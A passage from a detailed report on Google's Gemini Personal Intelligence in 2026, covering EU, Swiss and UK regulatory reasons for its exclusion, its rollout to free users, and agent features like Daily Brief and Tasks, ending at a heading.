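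The Gemini app is not on the list either, but the DMA covers virtual assistants, which it defines as software that handles requests and gives access to other services in response. Gemini seems to fit that definition, so the Commission could designate it later.

Article 5(2) can still apply to Gmail because only one of the combined services has to be on the list. The table shows how the rule applies to some typical requests.

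| Request | Source of the personal data | Designated service involved | Does Article 5(2) require consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hotel booking | Gmail | None | No |
| Match a receipt to a picture of the product | Gmail and Photos | None | No |
| Plan a trip from bookings and watched videos | Gmail and YouTube | YouTube | Yes |
| Suggest restaurants from bookings and saved places | Gmail and Maps | Maps | Yes |
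| Ask AI Mode for a coat that suits a booked trip | Gmail | Search | Yes |
| Continue an earlier conversation with Gemini | Past Gemini chats | None | No |

The division is less clear in practice. To answer a question about a hotel, Gemini might send details from the booking to Google Search, which is a designated service.

Even so, Google could probably have avoided triggering Article 5(2) by offering Europeans a version of the Gemini app that connected only to Gmail and Photos. That version would have been weaker, but when Americans first got Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, it could use only those two apps. The DMA therefore does not fully explain why Google didn't offer Europeans even a limited version.

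### Why an opt-in may not be enough

Personal Intelligence is off by default, but turning it on may not give Google the necessary consent because of what the user has to accept along with it.

In October 2025, the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission published draft advice on how the DMA fits with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (2025) treats personalized content, personalized advertising and service development as distinct purposes. A gatekeeper that wants to combine data for all three should offer a separate opt-in for each. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the draft does not mention AI training by name, but that such training is arguably service development.

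Google's current terms tie personal answers to training through the Keep Activity setting. Under the draft, someone in Paris should be able to let Gemini combine their Gmail and YouTube data for a holiday plan but refuse to let Google train on the result. Google would have to redesign the feature to allow this and would get less training data from Europeans who refused.

Advertising could add another consent choice for users. In October 2026, *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported a change to Google's privacy policy that appears to allow ads based on this data when Personal Intelligence is on. Google said the same month that it did not use Gemini chats for ads, so the change may concern its other products. In the EU, these ads would require consent even for Gmail data, because Google's advertising service is on the Commission's list.

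Other parts of the draft would be easier for Google to follow:

- **A less personalized alternative.** Users who refuse should get an equivalent service, without any loss of quality except what follows directly from the missing data. Gemini without Personal Intelligence probably qualifies.
- **Neutral design.** The buttons to accept and refuse should be equally easy to find, and the screen should not push users toward accepting.
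- **No repeated requests.** After a refusal, Google could ask again for the same purpose only once a year. If a user merely closes the invitation, that does not count as a refusal, so some of the repeated prompts that annoyed Android Central's writer might still be legal.

A single tap that connects four apps may also be acceptable. The draft calls for separate choices for separate purposes, not necessarily for separate apps, and encourages companies to avoid unnecessary consent screens.

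Article 5(2) allows a gatekeeper to use data across services it provides together, such as a shop and the payment system that completes the order, but the draft limits this exception to data strictly necessary for the connection. Google could try to use the exception to avoid the consent rule by arguing that Gemini and a designated service belong together. It would be hard to argue, though, that a search through years of YouTube history is strictly necessary.

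Since March 2024, Google has let EU users choose whether to link their data across Search, YouTube, Maps and other designated services. It could build on those settings, although someone who has refused to link YouTube might reasonably object to being asked again for Gemini.

When Google expanded Personal Intelligence in April, the guidelines were still a draft. The European Commission (2026) had said in March that it expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year. Google therefore had a reason to wait, since a European launch in April would have meant designing its consent screens for rules that might change within months.

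A mistake could also be expensive. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue under the DMA and 4 percent under the GDPR. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, so those limits would be about $40 billion and $16 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking Article 5(2) by making Facebook and Instagram users either let it combine their data for ads or pay for a subscription.

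### Rival assistants on Android

Another part of the DMA gives Google a commercial reason to hold features back. In July 2026, the EU required Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026). About 60 percent of smartphones in the EU run Android. TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) gives July 2027 as the deadline and notes that competitors cannot demand parity with an agent that Google does not offer in Europe.

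This argument is stronger for Spark, which acts through other software, than for Personal Intelligence. Gemini mostly finds personal data on Google's servers, which it can do from a web browser on any computer. The access rule also does not apply in Switzerland or the UK.

### Data protection law

The GDPR applies to all personal data a company handles, whichever service it comes from, so it would cover even a version of Personal Intelligence that read only Gmail. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data, and three of the possible bases matter here: the user consents, the use is necessary to fulfil a contract with the user, or the company has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

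Google might reasonably argue that it has to read a user's mail to provide a service the user has requested, such as finding a hotel booking. That argument would not cover training, because Gemini can find the booking without being trained on the mail. For data combinations covered by Article 5(2) of the DMA, Google could not rely on a contract or a legitimate interest, both of which the GDPR alone would leave open.

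EU law gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, and the most obvious one here is the user's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the rule broadly, so it also covers information that a company could infer from other data, even if the inference is wrong. If Gemini inferred someone's religion from photos of a church, the rule would cover that inference even if the person only liked the building.

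The hardest problem is other people's data. Suppose a user in Munich asks Gemini what to cook when a friend visits, and Gemini finds an email in which the friend mentions a diagnosis of diabetes. The user can consent to the use of their own health data, but not the friend's. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the legal protection for such data applies whether it is about the user or someone else.

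Regulators have not taken this reasoning so far as to rule out a search box in Gmail, which also processes sensitive messages from people who never agreed to it. A mailbox search returns an email to the person who received it, whereas Personal Intelligence can also draw conclusions about the sender, and Google may train on an excerpt. Training is the hardest of these uses to defend, because neither the friend nor the user needs it for the dinner.

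Companies also have to assess the risks before using data in ways that could seriously affect people. A system that searches a person's mail, photos and viewing history would almost certainly require such an assessment. Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, the Irish Data Protection Commission, had already delayed one Google chatbot in 2023 because the regulator had not received enough information.

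Google did not exclude Brazil from the April expansion, even though Brazil's data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. The difference may lie in how European courts and regulators apply the rules, and in the size of the fines.

### The EU AI Act

Some commentators blamed a different law. FoxxeLabs' *Google Excludes EEA from Personal Intelligence* presents the exclusion as the first major market split caused by the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The claim is weak, because the Act adds few duties that are specific to Personal Intelligence:

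| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Effect on Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training data, since August 2025 | Applies to Gemini models with or without the feature |
| Chatbots | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, planned from August 2026 | Easy to meet, and not yet in force in April |
| High-risk systems | Strict controls on uses such as hiring and credit decisions | A general personal assistant is not on the list |
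| Banned practices | Among others, no use of biometric data to infer a person's race or religion | Possibly relevant to photos |

Google already offers Gemini in the EU, so it has to meet the duties for general-purpose models there whether or not it launches Personal Intelligence.

The ban on certain biometric systems comes closest to creating a problem. Google could break the law if Gemini guessed a user's ethnic origin from the face they have identified as their own in Photos. But guessing their religion from a photo's location would not use their face. Google could prevent the forbidden kind of guess without withholding the whole feature.

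### What Switzerland and the UK reveal

Neither the DMA nor the AI Act is law in Switzerland or the UK. If either were the only obstacle, Google could have launched the feature in Zurich and London in April.

Apple's disputes with the EU show what an exclusion based on the DMA can look like. Belfiore (2026), in *Gemini Spark*, reports that in June 2026 Apple indefinitely postponed its new Siri in the EU because it disagreed with the Commission about how much access competing assistants should get. Apple cited an EU law and held Siri back only in the EU, while Google also kept Personal Intelligence out of Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google excluded the same places from Spark, and Belfiore found no reason for that exclusion in Google's documentation.

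Google also left out Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the EEA but not in the EU. The GDPR has applied to them since 2018. The DMA's text covers users in the EU, and it extends to these three countries only once they and the EU add it to the agreement that governs the EEA. Google's boundary therefore fits data protection law better than it fits the DMA.

The UK kept its version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the questions about sensitive facts and other people's emails are much the same there. Swiss law is less similar. Private companies there do not generally need a legal basis for every use of personal data, but when they rely on consent, it must be explicit for sensitive data and for "high-risk profiling". The law defines this as linking data in a way that allows someone to assess important aspects of a person's personality. Personal Intelligence could easily fit that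 description, since it links mail, photos and searches to work out a person's tastes and relationships.

Swiss courts can fine the individuals responsible up to 250,000 Swiss francs, far less than a fine of 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. Swiss law gives Google a reason to be careful in Switzerland, but probably not enough reason to stay out.

British competition law explains even less. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. The decision covers AI Mode but not the Gemini app, the product Google expanded in April. Unlike Article 5(2), the decision also did not automatically restrict how Google combines data.

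A simpler possibility is that Google treats the three areas as one for legal purposes. In *Why can't I use AI Studio yet?*, a thread on a Google forum, Hinduja, a user from Geneva, asked why the developer tool was unavailable. The reply quoted the terms for the Gemini API, which lets other companies build Gemini into their own software. Those terms require developers to use the paid version for apps they offer in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. Google can use prompts from the free version, but not the paid version, to improve its products, so here, too, it restricted a product that involves training on people's data. Google's policy on consent for online advertising uses the same three areas.

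Other companies group these countries in the same way. When OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats in April 2025, it left out the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI was not a gatekeeper under the DMA, so Article 5(2) cannot have been the reason. By June it had begun to offer the feature there too, off by default.

Grouping the three regions lets Google review one set of consent screens instead of three, but it can also leave people without a feature for longer than their own country's law requires. Swiss users, for example, may be waiting mainly because of rules that do not apply to them.

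### Earlier AI launches that came late to Europe

Companies have delayed AI products in the EU several times, for different reasons.

| Product | First public release | EU release | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, later renamed Gemini | 21 March 2023, US and UK | 13 July 2023 | Almost 4 months | The Irish regulator said Google had not supplied enough information about privacy |
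| Meta AI | 27 September 2023, US | 20 March 2025 | Almost 18 months | Meta cited regulators' objections to training on Europeans' posts, and later the complexity of EU rules |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024, US and other countries | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Apple said the DMA's demands for compatibility with other companies' products could weaken security |

Personal Intelligence has already been delayed longer than Bard and Apple Intelligence were. By early December 2026, almost eleven months had passed since its US launch and almost eight since the April expansion.

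Bard is the closest precedent, since it was also a Google product and raised questions about the same privacy law. Google changed Bard to give users more information and control over their data before releasing it in the EU. But Bard was available in the UK at launch, even though the UK had its own version of the GDPR. Google can therefore choose to treat the UK separately, and it groups the three areas out of habit rather than by a fixed rule.

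A company can also launch a reduced version in Europe, as Meta did with Meta AI. The first European release offered only text chat, without the image tools that Americans had, and Meta said it had not trained the model on data from its EU users. Google's equivalent would be a version of Personal Intelligence with fewer connected apps and no training on the results.

The reasons in the table come mostly from the companies or regulators involved, who have an interest in how the public sees each delay. A company may find it convenient to blame a law when its product is also unfinished or expensive to run. For Personal Intelligence, there is no stated explanation to check.

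### Movement between April and December

Google has offered other Gemini products in Europe. TechInsights' *Google Expands Gemini for Home Globally* (2026) reports that on 7 April, a week before the Personal Intelligence expansion, Google announced early access to its smart-home assistant in 16 more countries across Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. In September, Google offered European subscribers new voice features in Gmail and an image tool, TNW reported.

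Around June, Google launched chat memories for Gemini in the UK, letting the assistant use what a person has said in earlier conversations. This brought the UK closer to Personal Intelligence but did not add the connected apps available elsewhere. Chat memories are easier to justify under data protection law than access to a mailbox, because they come from what users chose to tell Gemini, while a mailbox is full of messages that other people wrote.

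On 14 July, Google brought its browser assistant to the UK (Moon, 2026, *Google brings Gemini in Chrome to UK users*) but excluded the country from the wider release of Spark. The browser assistant can be useful with only the page on the screen, whereas Spark depends much more on a person's accounts.

Simons reports that Google extended Tasks, as Spark is now called, to more markets on 3 December. Woodward credited new Gemini models for the expansion and wrote, "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next". Simons says the delay is apparently due to privacy regulations.

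Woodward was talking about Tasks and gave no date. His remark is still relevant to Personal Intelligence because an agent that arranges someone's travel and calendar also has to read their personal data. If Google solves the consent problem for Tasks, it will probably have solved much of it for Personal Intelligence too. Google still lists the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria as excluded on its product page.

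### Protection for users, or a cost to them

Supporters of the European rules can see the delay as evidence that the rules work. Google can combine data from services with hundreds of millions of daily users, which smaller competitors cannot do. The DMA aims to limit that advantage by banning such combination unless the user agrees, so Google has to make an offer that users will accept. In the meantime, Google does not train on excerpts that Personal Intelligence takes from Europeans' mail. This also protects friends and relatives whose messages are in that mail, without their having to change a setting.

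But neither law forbids an assistant from reading a person's email with proper consent. The DMA is supposed to let people choose between a more and a less personalized service, and Europeans currently have only the less personalized one. The rules have protected them from Google's current terms, but Google has not yet offered them better ones.

Critics count the missing features as a harm. The headline of Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) lists "delayed features and unclear benefits" alongside fines. TNW notes that Europeans pay for the same subscriptions but do not get the agent that Google uses to promote them. The loss is probably greatest for people who most need help searching, such as someone with poor eyesight who has to find one booking among thousands of emails.

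In *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, Bologa (2026) sees a conflict within European policy, which tries to open technology markets while strictly protecting privacy. The conflict arises with assistants like Gemini. Competitors could match Gemini more easily if users could send them their Google data, and the DMA gives people a right to transfer data from designated services. But the transferred data may contain information about other people, such as a friend's diagnosis, so more competition could mean that more companies hold such information.

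How far the law is to blame for the exclusion depends on whether Google could have launched a lawful version earlier. It probably could have offered one that read only Gmail and Photos and let users choose separately whether to allow training on their data. That would have avoided Article 5(2) for most requests and removed the use of data that is hardest to defend under the GDPR, but the problem of sensitive facts about other people would have remained. Google may have decided that this version was not worth building, or its lawyers may have thought even this was too risky.

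## April to December 2026: access for free users

Free users outside the United States also had to wait for Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app. In April 2026, Google expected to offer it to them "in the next few weeks", according to Android Authority. Google has not announced when they got access, but the earliest sign that they had it dates from early September, almost five months after that estimate. Google moved faster in Search, where it announced free access in most of the world on 19 May.

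### The wait in the Gemini app

Google gave similar estimates in several countries. In Malaysia, Google wrote that it aimed to reach free users "in the coming weeks". Business Today's *Google's Personal Intelligence rolls out to Gemini app in India* (2026) reported the same plan for India, and WiFi HiFi's *Gemini Personal Intelligence* described a launch in Canada that also began with subscribers. None of these sources gave a date.

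In late May, six weeks after the expansion, Google's British English product page still had "Subscription and setup required" at the bottom. By early September, the American version had only "Setup required", although Google described the feature there as available to "eligible users globally", with the usual exceptions.

This is weak evidence of a change over the summer. Americans had been getting the feature free since March, so Google may have written the American footer for them. The May footer may also have been out of date. Google still required a paid plan in its March setup instructions, even though its free American rollout began that month.

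Google's release notes up to 29 July don't mention free access abroad, but they also omit the April expansion, so their silence means little.

| Place | Google's plan for free users in April | Later evidence about the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| India | "Coming weeks" | Free task features in November |
| Malaysia | "Coming weeks" | No dated announcement |
| Canada | After subscribers | No dated announcement |
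| Arab countries except Syria | "Coming weeks" | No dated announcement |
| Australia and South Korea | Excluded, even for subscribers | No longer on the list of exclusions in May |
| Nigeria | Excluded, even for subscribers | Still excluded in late November |

The evidence for India comes from the Hindi news site Jagran (2026), which reported on features that let Gemini shop, book appointments and organize a schedule. Gemini can hardly organize someone's schedule without seeing their calendar, so free users in India could probably connect at least some of their apps by then. This doesn't establish that they had Personal Intelligence, because Google released the task features separately and older versions of Gemini could already read a calendar without it.

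### AI Mode in nearly 200 countries

Subscribers abroad had also complained about AI Mode. In March, one asked Google's Nick Fox whether the company had forgotten its paying customers outside the US. Fox replied, "working on it, stay tuned." Search Engine Roundtable took this to mean a wider release for paid users (*Google "Working" On Expanding AI Mode Personal Intelligence Globally*, 2026).

On 19 May, Google expanded Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to "nearly 200 countries and territories across 98 languages", with no subscription required, according to its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Google did not limit this expansion to paying users first. Users could connect Gmail and Google Photos, and Google planned to add Calendar.

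People set up Personal Intelligence in AI Mode separately from the Gemini app, in their account's Search personalization settings. Google warns that the Photos connection is not available in all regions. For several weeks or months, a free user in many countries could therefore probably get personalized clothing suggestions for a booked trip from AI Mode but not from the Gemini app.

Google did not publish a list of the countries with its announcement, so it is unclear whether any were in Europe. Google's list of places where AI Mode is available doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show which of them have Personal Intelligence. By October 2025, AI Mode had reached more than 200 countries and territories, including many in Europe (Budaraju, 2025, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*). "Nearly 200" is fewer, so Google must have left out some of those places.

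The country counts are consistent with a European exclusion. In May 2026, people were using the Gemini app in 230 countries, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). If AI Mode was available in about as many, removing Nigeria and the 32 European countries that Google excluded from Personal Intelligence in the app would leave about 197. The match could be a coincidence, but the DMA's consent rule also applies to Search, which gave Google a legal reason to leave out the EU.

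European countries outside the EEA, such as Serbia and Ukraine, may well have been included. Google's exclusions for the app do not cover them.

### Conflicting information for Nigeria

Nigerians had particular trouble finding out what they could use. *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026), a report by the African technology news site TechCabal, concluded that Nigeria was among the nearly 200 countries. But on the same day, Google's subscription page still listed Personal Intelligence as a US-only feature of the AI Ultra plan.

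TechCabal advised Nigerians to treat the feature as announced but not yet confirmed. They could check by opening AI Mode and looking for the option to connect Gmail and Photos. But the article was inconsistent, because its table of release dates described the expansion as excluding Nigeria.

The subscription page was probably out of date, because by 19 May subscribers to all three plans had been able to use Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in most of the world for five weeks. TechCabal's conclusion that AI Mode's expansion included Nigeria was also uncertain, because Google had said how many countries were included but had not named them.

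Some of the confusion may come from the shared product name. Google's product page for the Gemini app still excluded Nigeria in late November. Nigeria could have been excluded from the app but included in AI Mode, in which case TechCabal's two statements were both true, but of different products. A Nigerian who read only the app's page might not have looked for the option in Search.

### Personalized images and other delayed features

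Even in the US, free users got Personal Intelligence in stages. In March, it did not work with image generation. In April, Google connected it to Nano Banana, its image model, so that Gemini could use information about a user to make images. Bonggolto reports that only paying subscribers could do this until 29 June, when Google made it free for eligible users in the US.

Sharon (2026), in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, gives the example prompt "design my dream house". The user doesn't have to describe the style, rooms and surroundings, because Gemini can infer their taste from the connected apps. For "create an illustration of me and my favorite things", Gemini can also use pictures of the user from Google Photos, so they don't have to upload any.

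Gemini can make the same inference errors in images as in text, so the parent at the golf course might get an illustration full of golf clubs.

Google also advertises the feature as a way to put "you and your loved ones" into new scenes, so relatives in a user's photo library may appear in generated pictures without having opted in.

By the end of July, Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) described personalized images as available to all users in the US. In late November, Google's product page still listed the version that uses Google Photos as available only in the US. Free users elsewhere could not use it, and subscribers there probably couldn't either.

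Later features took longer to become free:

| Feature | First subscribers | Free users | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, US | 14 January | From 17 March | 2 months |
| Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, US | 22 January | 17 March | Almost 2 months |
| Personalized images, US | April | 29 June | 2 to 3 months |
| Daily Brief, US | 19 May | From 9 September | Almost 4 months |
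| Tasks, first called Spark | Late May, US | 17 November, in six countries | Almost 6 months |

*Google Just Made This Premium Gemini Feature Free For Everyone* (Hawkins, 2026) covered the free release of Daily Brief, the morning digest, although that release began only in the US. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) covered the free release of Tasks.

Cost may explain the longer delays, since Gemini prepares a Daily Brief overnight whether or not the user reads it, and a task can involve many steps. Google may also have wanted more time to test Tasks, because a wrong purchase does more harm than a wrong book recommendation.

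### What free users still lack

The main difference between free and paid accounts is how much people can use them. TechCabal reports that since May, Google has reset each user's allowance in the Gemini app every five hours until they reach a weekly limit. If a free account allowed ten requests like the earlier restaurant example in five hours, an AI Plus account would allow twenty, AI Pro forty, and the most expensive Ultra plan eight hundred. A free user planning a family holiday in one evening could run out halfway through, while someone who looks up one booking a day might never notice the limit.

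Free users also get less capable models for difficult questions. In early December, they still could not use Gemini 4 Neon or Carbon in the app, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcement. A subscriber using one of those models may therefore get a better answer than a free user who asks the same question about the same mailbox.

Several features that act on a user's behalf still required a subscription at launch. In India, Google released Gemini in Chrome free on Android phones in October, with access to Calendar and the note-taking app Keep. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India* that only Pro and Ultra subscribers there got auto browse, which carries out multi-step tasks on websites. In Search, Google planned to give subscribers to the same two plans first access to information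 agents, which watch for news on a subject the user chooses.

Other paid features mostly make it more convenient to do things free users can already do. Gmail Live, which Google announced in May for Pro and Ultra, lets people search their inbox by voice for details such as a flight gate. Someone with free access to Personal Intelligence can ask Gemini for the same information.

### Why Google gives the feature away

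Google has explained the expansion only briefly. In January, Woodward described the paid test as a way to learn before extending the feature to free users. In March, Google cited users' appreciation of the feature. In its release notes, it repeatedly says it aims to make Gemini "the most helpful AI assistant for everyone". Google has not published a business case, so the explanations below are inferences from its products and market.

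Reach is probably the most important reason for extending access to free users. The Gemini app had more than 900 million monthly users in May 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier, and AI Mode had more than a billion. Google has not said how many of these users pay, but a subscriber-only feature would miss most users of a free app this large. Free access also gives Google more prompts and responses, which its terms allow it to use for training.

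Competition is another likely reason. PhoneArena's *Google is expanding one of the best Gemini features across the world* argues that ChatGPT and Claude have advanced memory features but must be set up manually to reach a person's calendar, email or photos. Google already runs those services for its users. MacRumors also pointed to Apple, which had delayed a version of Siri with similar access to personal data. By making Personal Intelligence free early, Google could get people used to its assistant before Apple's arrived.

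The advantage depends on users wanting to share their data. PhoneArena asked its readers how much access they would give an AI, and almost 70 percent answered that they didn't want to use AI and would give it none. Only 8 percent would share everything. The percentages are consistent with just 155 votes, and people who answer such polls are not typical of Gemini's users. Still, many people may leave the feature off even when it is free.

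Personalization may also help Google keep its users. In March, when Google introduced tools for importing chats from other assistants, it wrote that starting over with a new one "can feel daunting". Leaving Gemini after months of corrections and conversations can feel daunting too. But this lock-in is limited, because Google's import tool has users ask their old assistant for a summary of the information it has about them and paste it into Gemini, and they could do the same in reverse. Twenty years of email in Gmail are harder to move, and a rival would need permission to read them.

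The strongest reason against free access is cost, because a personal question makes the model read much more text. The forty restaurant bookings in the earlier example contain 12,000 tokens, while the question has fewer than twenty. If all 900 million users asked one such question a day, and reading a million tokens cost Google an assumed 50 cents, the reading alone would cost $5.4 million a day. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. The real figure could be much lower, since many users are in excluded countries or never turn the feature on, and context packing can replace the bookings with a short summary. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out the cost of running searches and writing answers.

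Google can limit this cost by capping usage over five-hour and weekly periods and by choosing which model free users get. The caps also give frequent users a reason to subscribe. Someone who finds Gemini useful for planning a trip but runs out of requests partway through may decide that AI Plus is worth $4.99 a month.

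## May to December 2026: from answering questions to carrying out tasks

On 19 May 2026, Google opened Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to most of the world and announced two products that use the same personal data without waiting for a question. Daily Brief checks a user's mail and calendar each morning and lists what needs attention. Gemini Spark is an agent, a system in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, and it can keep working while the user is asleep.

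Spark's predecessor was Gemini Agent, an experimental tool that in November 2025 Google gave to Ultra subscribers in the United States. It could already use Gmail and Calendar to complete a task. Later products reached far more people.

### Daily Brief

According to Google's product page, *Daily Brief*, Gemini writes the brief once a day from Gmail, Google Calendar and past Gemini chats. The user cannot choose the time. *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (Li, 2026) describes three parts: urgent items such as approaching deadlines, other items with dates, and suggested steps towards long-term goals.

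Gemini reads the user's mail, ranks the items and sends a morning notification without being asked. It can also draft a reply or add an event to the calendar, but the user has to start these tasks from the brief.

In its May announcement, Google wrote that Gemini gathers the information for the brief "once you opt in", but in its June instructions it wrote that the brief works automatically for anyone eligible. At the time, that meant adult American subscribers who had turned on Gemini's memory and connected Workspace. Someone who had done both only to ask questions could therefore start getting a brief they had never requested, though they could turn it off.

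Americans have been able to use Daily Brief without a subscription since early September. Droid Life's *Google makes Gemini's Daily Brief a free feature* (2026) describes it as much smarter than a basic recap. This is the impression of one fan who checks the brief every day and already liked CC, the Google experiment that became Daily Brief.

### Gemini Spark

Spark runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working after the user closes the laptop. The October version of Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists what the agent can read, including contacts, Photos, YouTube, Workspace apps such as Gmail and Drive, and Search services such as Maps, Flights and Hotels.

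A user can give Spark a single task or a schedule that runs at a set time or in response to an event. Google's examples include checking credit card statements each month for new subscription fees, and collecting deadlines from a school's emails and sending them to both parents. Spark can work on up to 15 tasks at once.

It can search, read, summarize and plan without asking each time. Google designed it to ask before it sends a message, changes the user's data, buys something, submits a web form or signs in to a website with the user's Google account.

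Spark runs errands on the web by controlling a browser. If it uses Chrome on the user's computer, it can open every site where the user is signed in. In September, TNW reported that Spark could also use saved passwords, with permission, to schedule viewings or begin booking a flight. Spark can instead use a remote browser on Google's servers, which keeps working when the user's computer is off but has to stop when a site asks the user to sign in.

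Google first offered Spark to American Ultra subscribers in late May. On 17 June, it began extending Spark to most other countries, though not to Europe. On 14 July, it added six more markets, including India and Japan, and every language available in the Gemini app. Two days later, it opened Spark to American Pro subscribers, which lowered the price of the cheapest US plan with Spark from $100 a month to $19.99.

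### Links to outside services

Google also connected Gemini to more third-party services. On 19 May, it announced links to OpenTable, Instacart and the design tool Canva. These links use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI system to send requests to other software. The OpenTable and Instacart links worked only in American English at first.

Spark got the three links on 1 July, and the file-storage service Dropbox and the property site Zillow followed on 7 July. Since 29 June, users have also been able to connect other services that support MCP.

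Gemini can find a restaurant booking in Gmail without the email leaving Google, but to make a booking it has to give OpenTable at least a name, a time and the number of guests. If it adds that one guest has a nut allergy, it also shares that person's health information with the restaurant.

An Instacart order is a purchase, so Spark should ask for approval before placing it. Reserving a table is usually free, and Google does not name reservations in its list of actions that need approval. Gemini may still ask, since a reservation could count as a message or a web form.

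### In the car and on the phone

On 20 October, Google brought Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* that cars with Google's software built in would get it in the coming months. Gemini had been able to find information in a driver's email since November 2025. Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* that Gemini can now also draw on Photos and Maps, for example to give directions to an appointment or suggest a restaurant the driver might like.

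In these examples Gemini only supplies information, so the driver has nothing to approve. But a driver cannot safely open the email an answer came from, so mistakes are harder to catch than they would be at a desk.

Gemini Intelligence is Google's name for a group of AI features on newer Android phones. It first appeared in the summer on the Pixel 11 and several Samsung models. On 10 November, Google extended it to the Pixel 10 and a Motorola phone, as Thirumalai announced in *Gemini Intelligence* (2026). Newsroom America's *Gemini Intelligence Expands to Motorola and Pixel 10, Adds Prompt-Built Widgets* (2026) reports that a new tool can use Gmail, Calendar and Search to build a widget for the phone's screen, such as a trip dashboard or a monthly spending tracker.

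Another feature lets Gemini use the phone's apps to order food, book a table or call a ride. The user watches the progress and taps to confirm, according to Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*. *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* (Keverenge, 2026) lists India, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US as the countries that have the feature.

The UK's place on that list is surprising, because Google excluded the country from both Spark and Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app. A likely reason is that ordering a taxi through a phone app requires little data from the user's mail or search history. If so, Google is more cautious in the UK about personal data than about agents.

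### Tasks in Gemini

Google renamed Spark "Tasks" in October. On 17 November, Woodward announced that it was free in the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that five weeks earlier, Google had offered it only to Pro and Ultra subscribers. On 3 December, Simons reported that Google had added 184 markets, for a total of 190.

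Google also added features that started in the US:

- Gemini can phone businesses, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.
- Users can give it tasks by text message or by forwarding an email.
- It can pay with a token, a substitute for the card number, from Visa or Mastercard.

Woodward's minivan appears again in the announcement. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) reports that after a warning light came on, Gemini phoned two dealerships and found a service appointment that suited Woodward's calendar. Gemini also looked for the cause of an unusually high electricity bill and bought a charger.

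Users can set a budget, and Gemini needs their approval before it gives out payment details or private account information. It can compare prices or read old bills without approval. Google concedes that the agent makes mistakes and that it sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

### One delayed flight

Suppose a traveller in Chicago has a flight to Lisbon at 9 p.m. on Friday, and the airline emails that it will now leave at 12:20 a.m. on Saturday. Gemini reads this as Saturday night, almost a full day too late. People make this mistake too. Google included confused dates in the errors it listed in January.

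| Product | If Gemini reads the date correctly | If Gemini reads it as Saturday night |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence, as released in April | The traveller asks when the flight leaves and gets the new time | The answer is wrong, but the traveller is already thinking about the flight and may open the email |
| Daily Brief | The traveller learns of the delay without asking | The traveller may never open the email, and stays at home on Friday night |
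| Tasks | Gemini moves the taxi to later on Friday evening | Gemini moves the taxi, the hotel and a dinner in Lisbon by a day |

The agent's mistake does more harm partly because there are more bookings to repair, and partly because it removes a warning sign. The Saturday dinner in Lisbon would originally have shown the traveller that a Saturday night departure made no sense. Once Gemini has moved the dinner to Sunday, the calendar matches the wrong departure date. If the traveller then asks Gemini when to leave for the airport, it may find the altered calendar and repeat the wrong date.

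The following figures are invented to show how the cost could grow. Out of 1,000 delays like this one, Gemini misreads ten. A missed flight costs $800, and fixing the other bookings costs another $300.

- **Personal Intelligence:** eight of the ten travellers check the email, so two miss their flights. The cost is 2 × $800 = $1,600.
- **Daily Brief:** only five check. The cost is 5 × $800 = $4,000.
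- **Tasks:** only three notice in time, because the calendar now looks right. The cost is 7 × ($800 + $300) = $7,700.

About two thirds of the increase from $1,600 to $7,700 comes from travellers who no longer notice the error, and the rest comes from the extra bookings. The example leaves out the benefits, which also grow. If the airline had moved the flight earlier instead, a correct brief could have kept a traveller who had not read the email from missing it.

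An agent can also react faster than the brief. If the airline writes about a delay on Friday afternoon, the next brief comes on Saturday morning, after the plane has left. A schedule in Tasks can run in response to the delay. In Google's cautious example, Gemini notifies the user and proposes a new itinerary but does not change the bookings.

### How much confirmation helps

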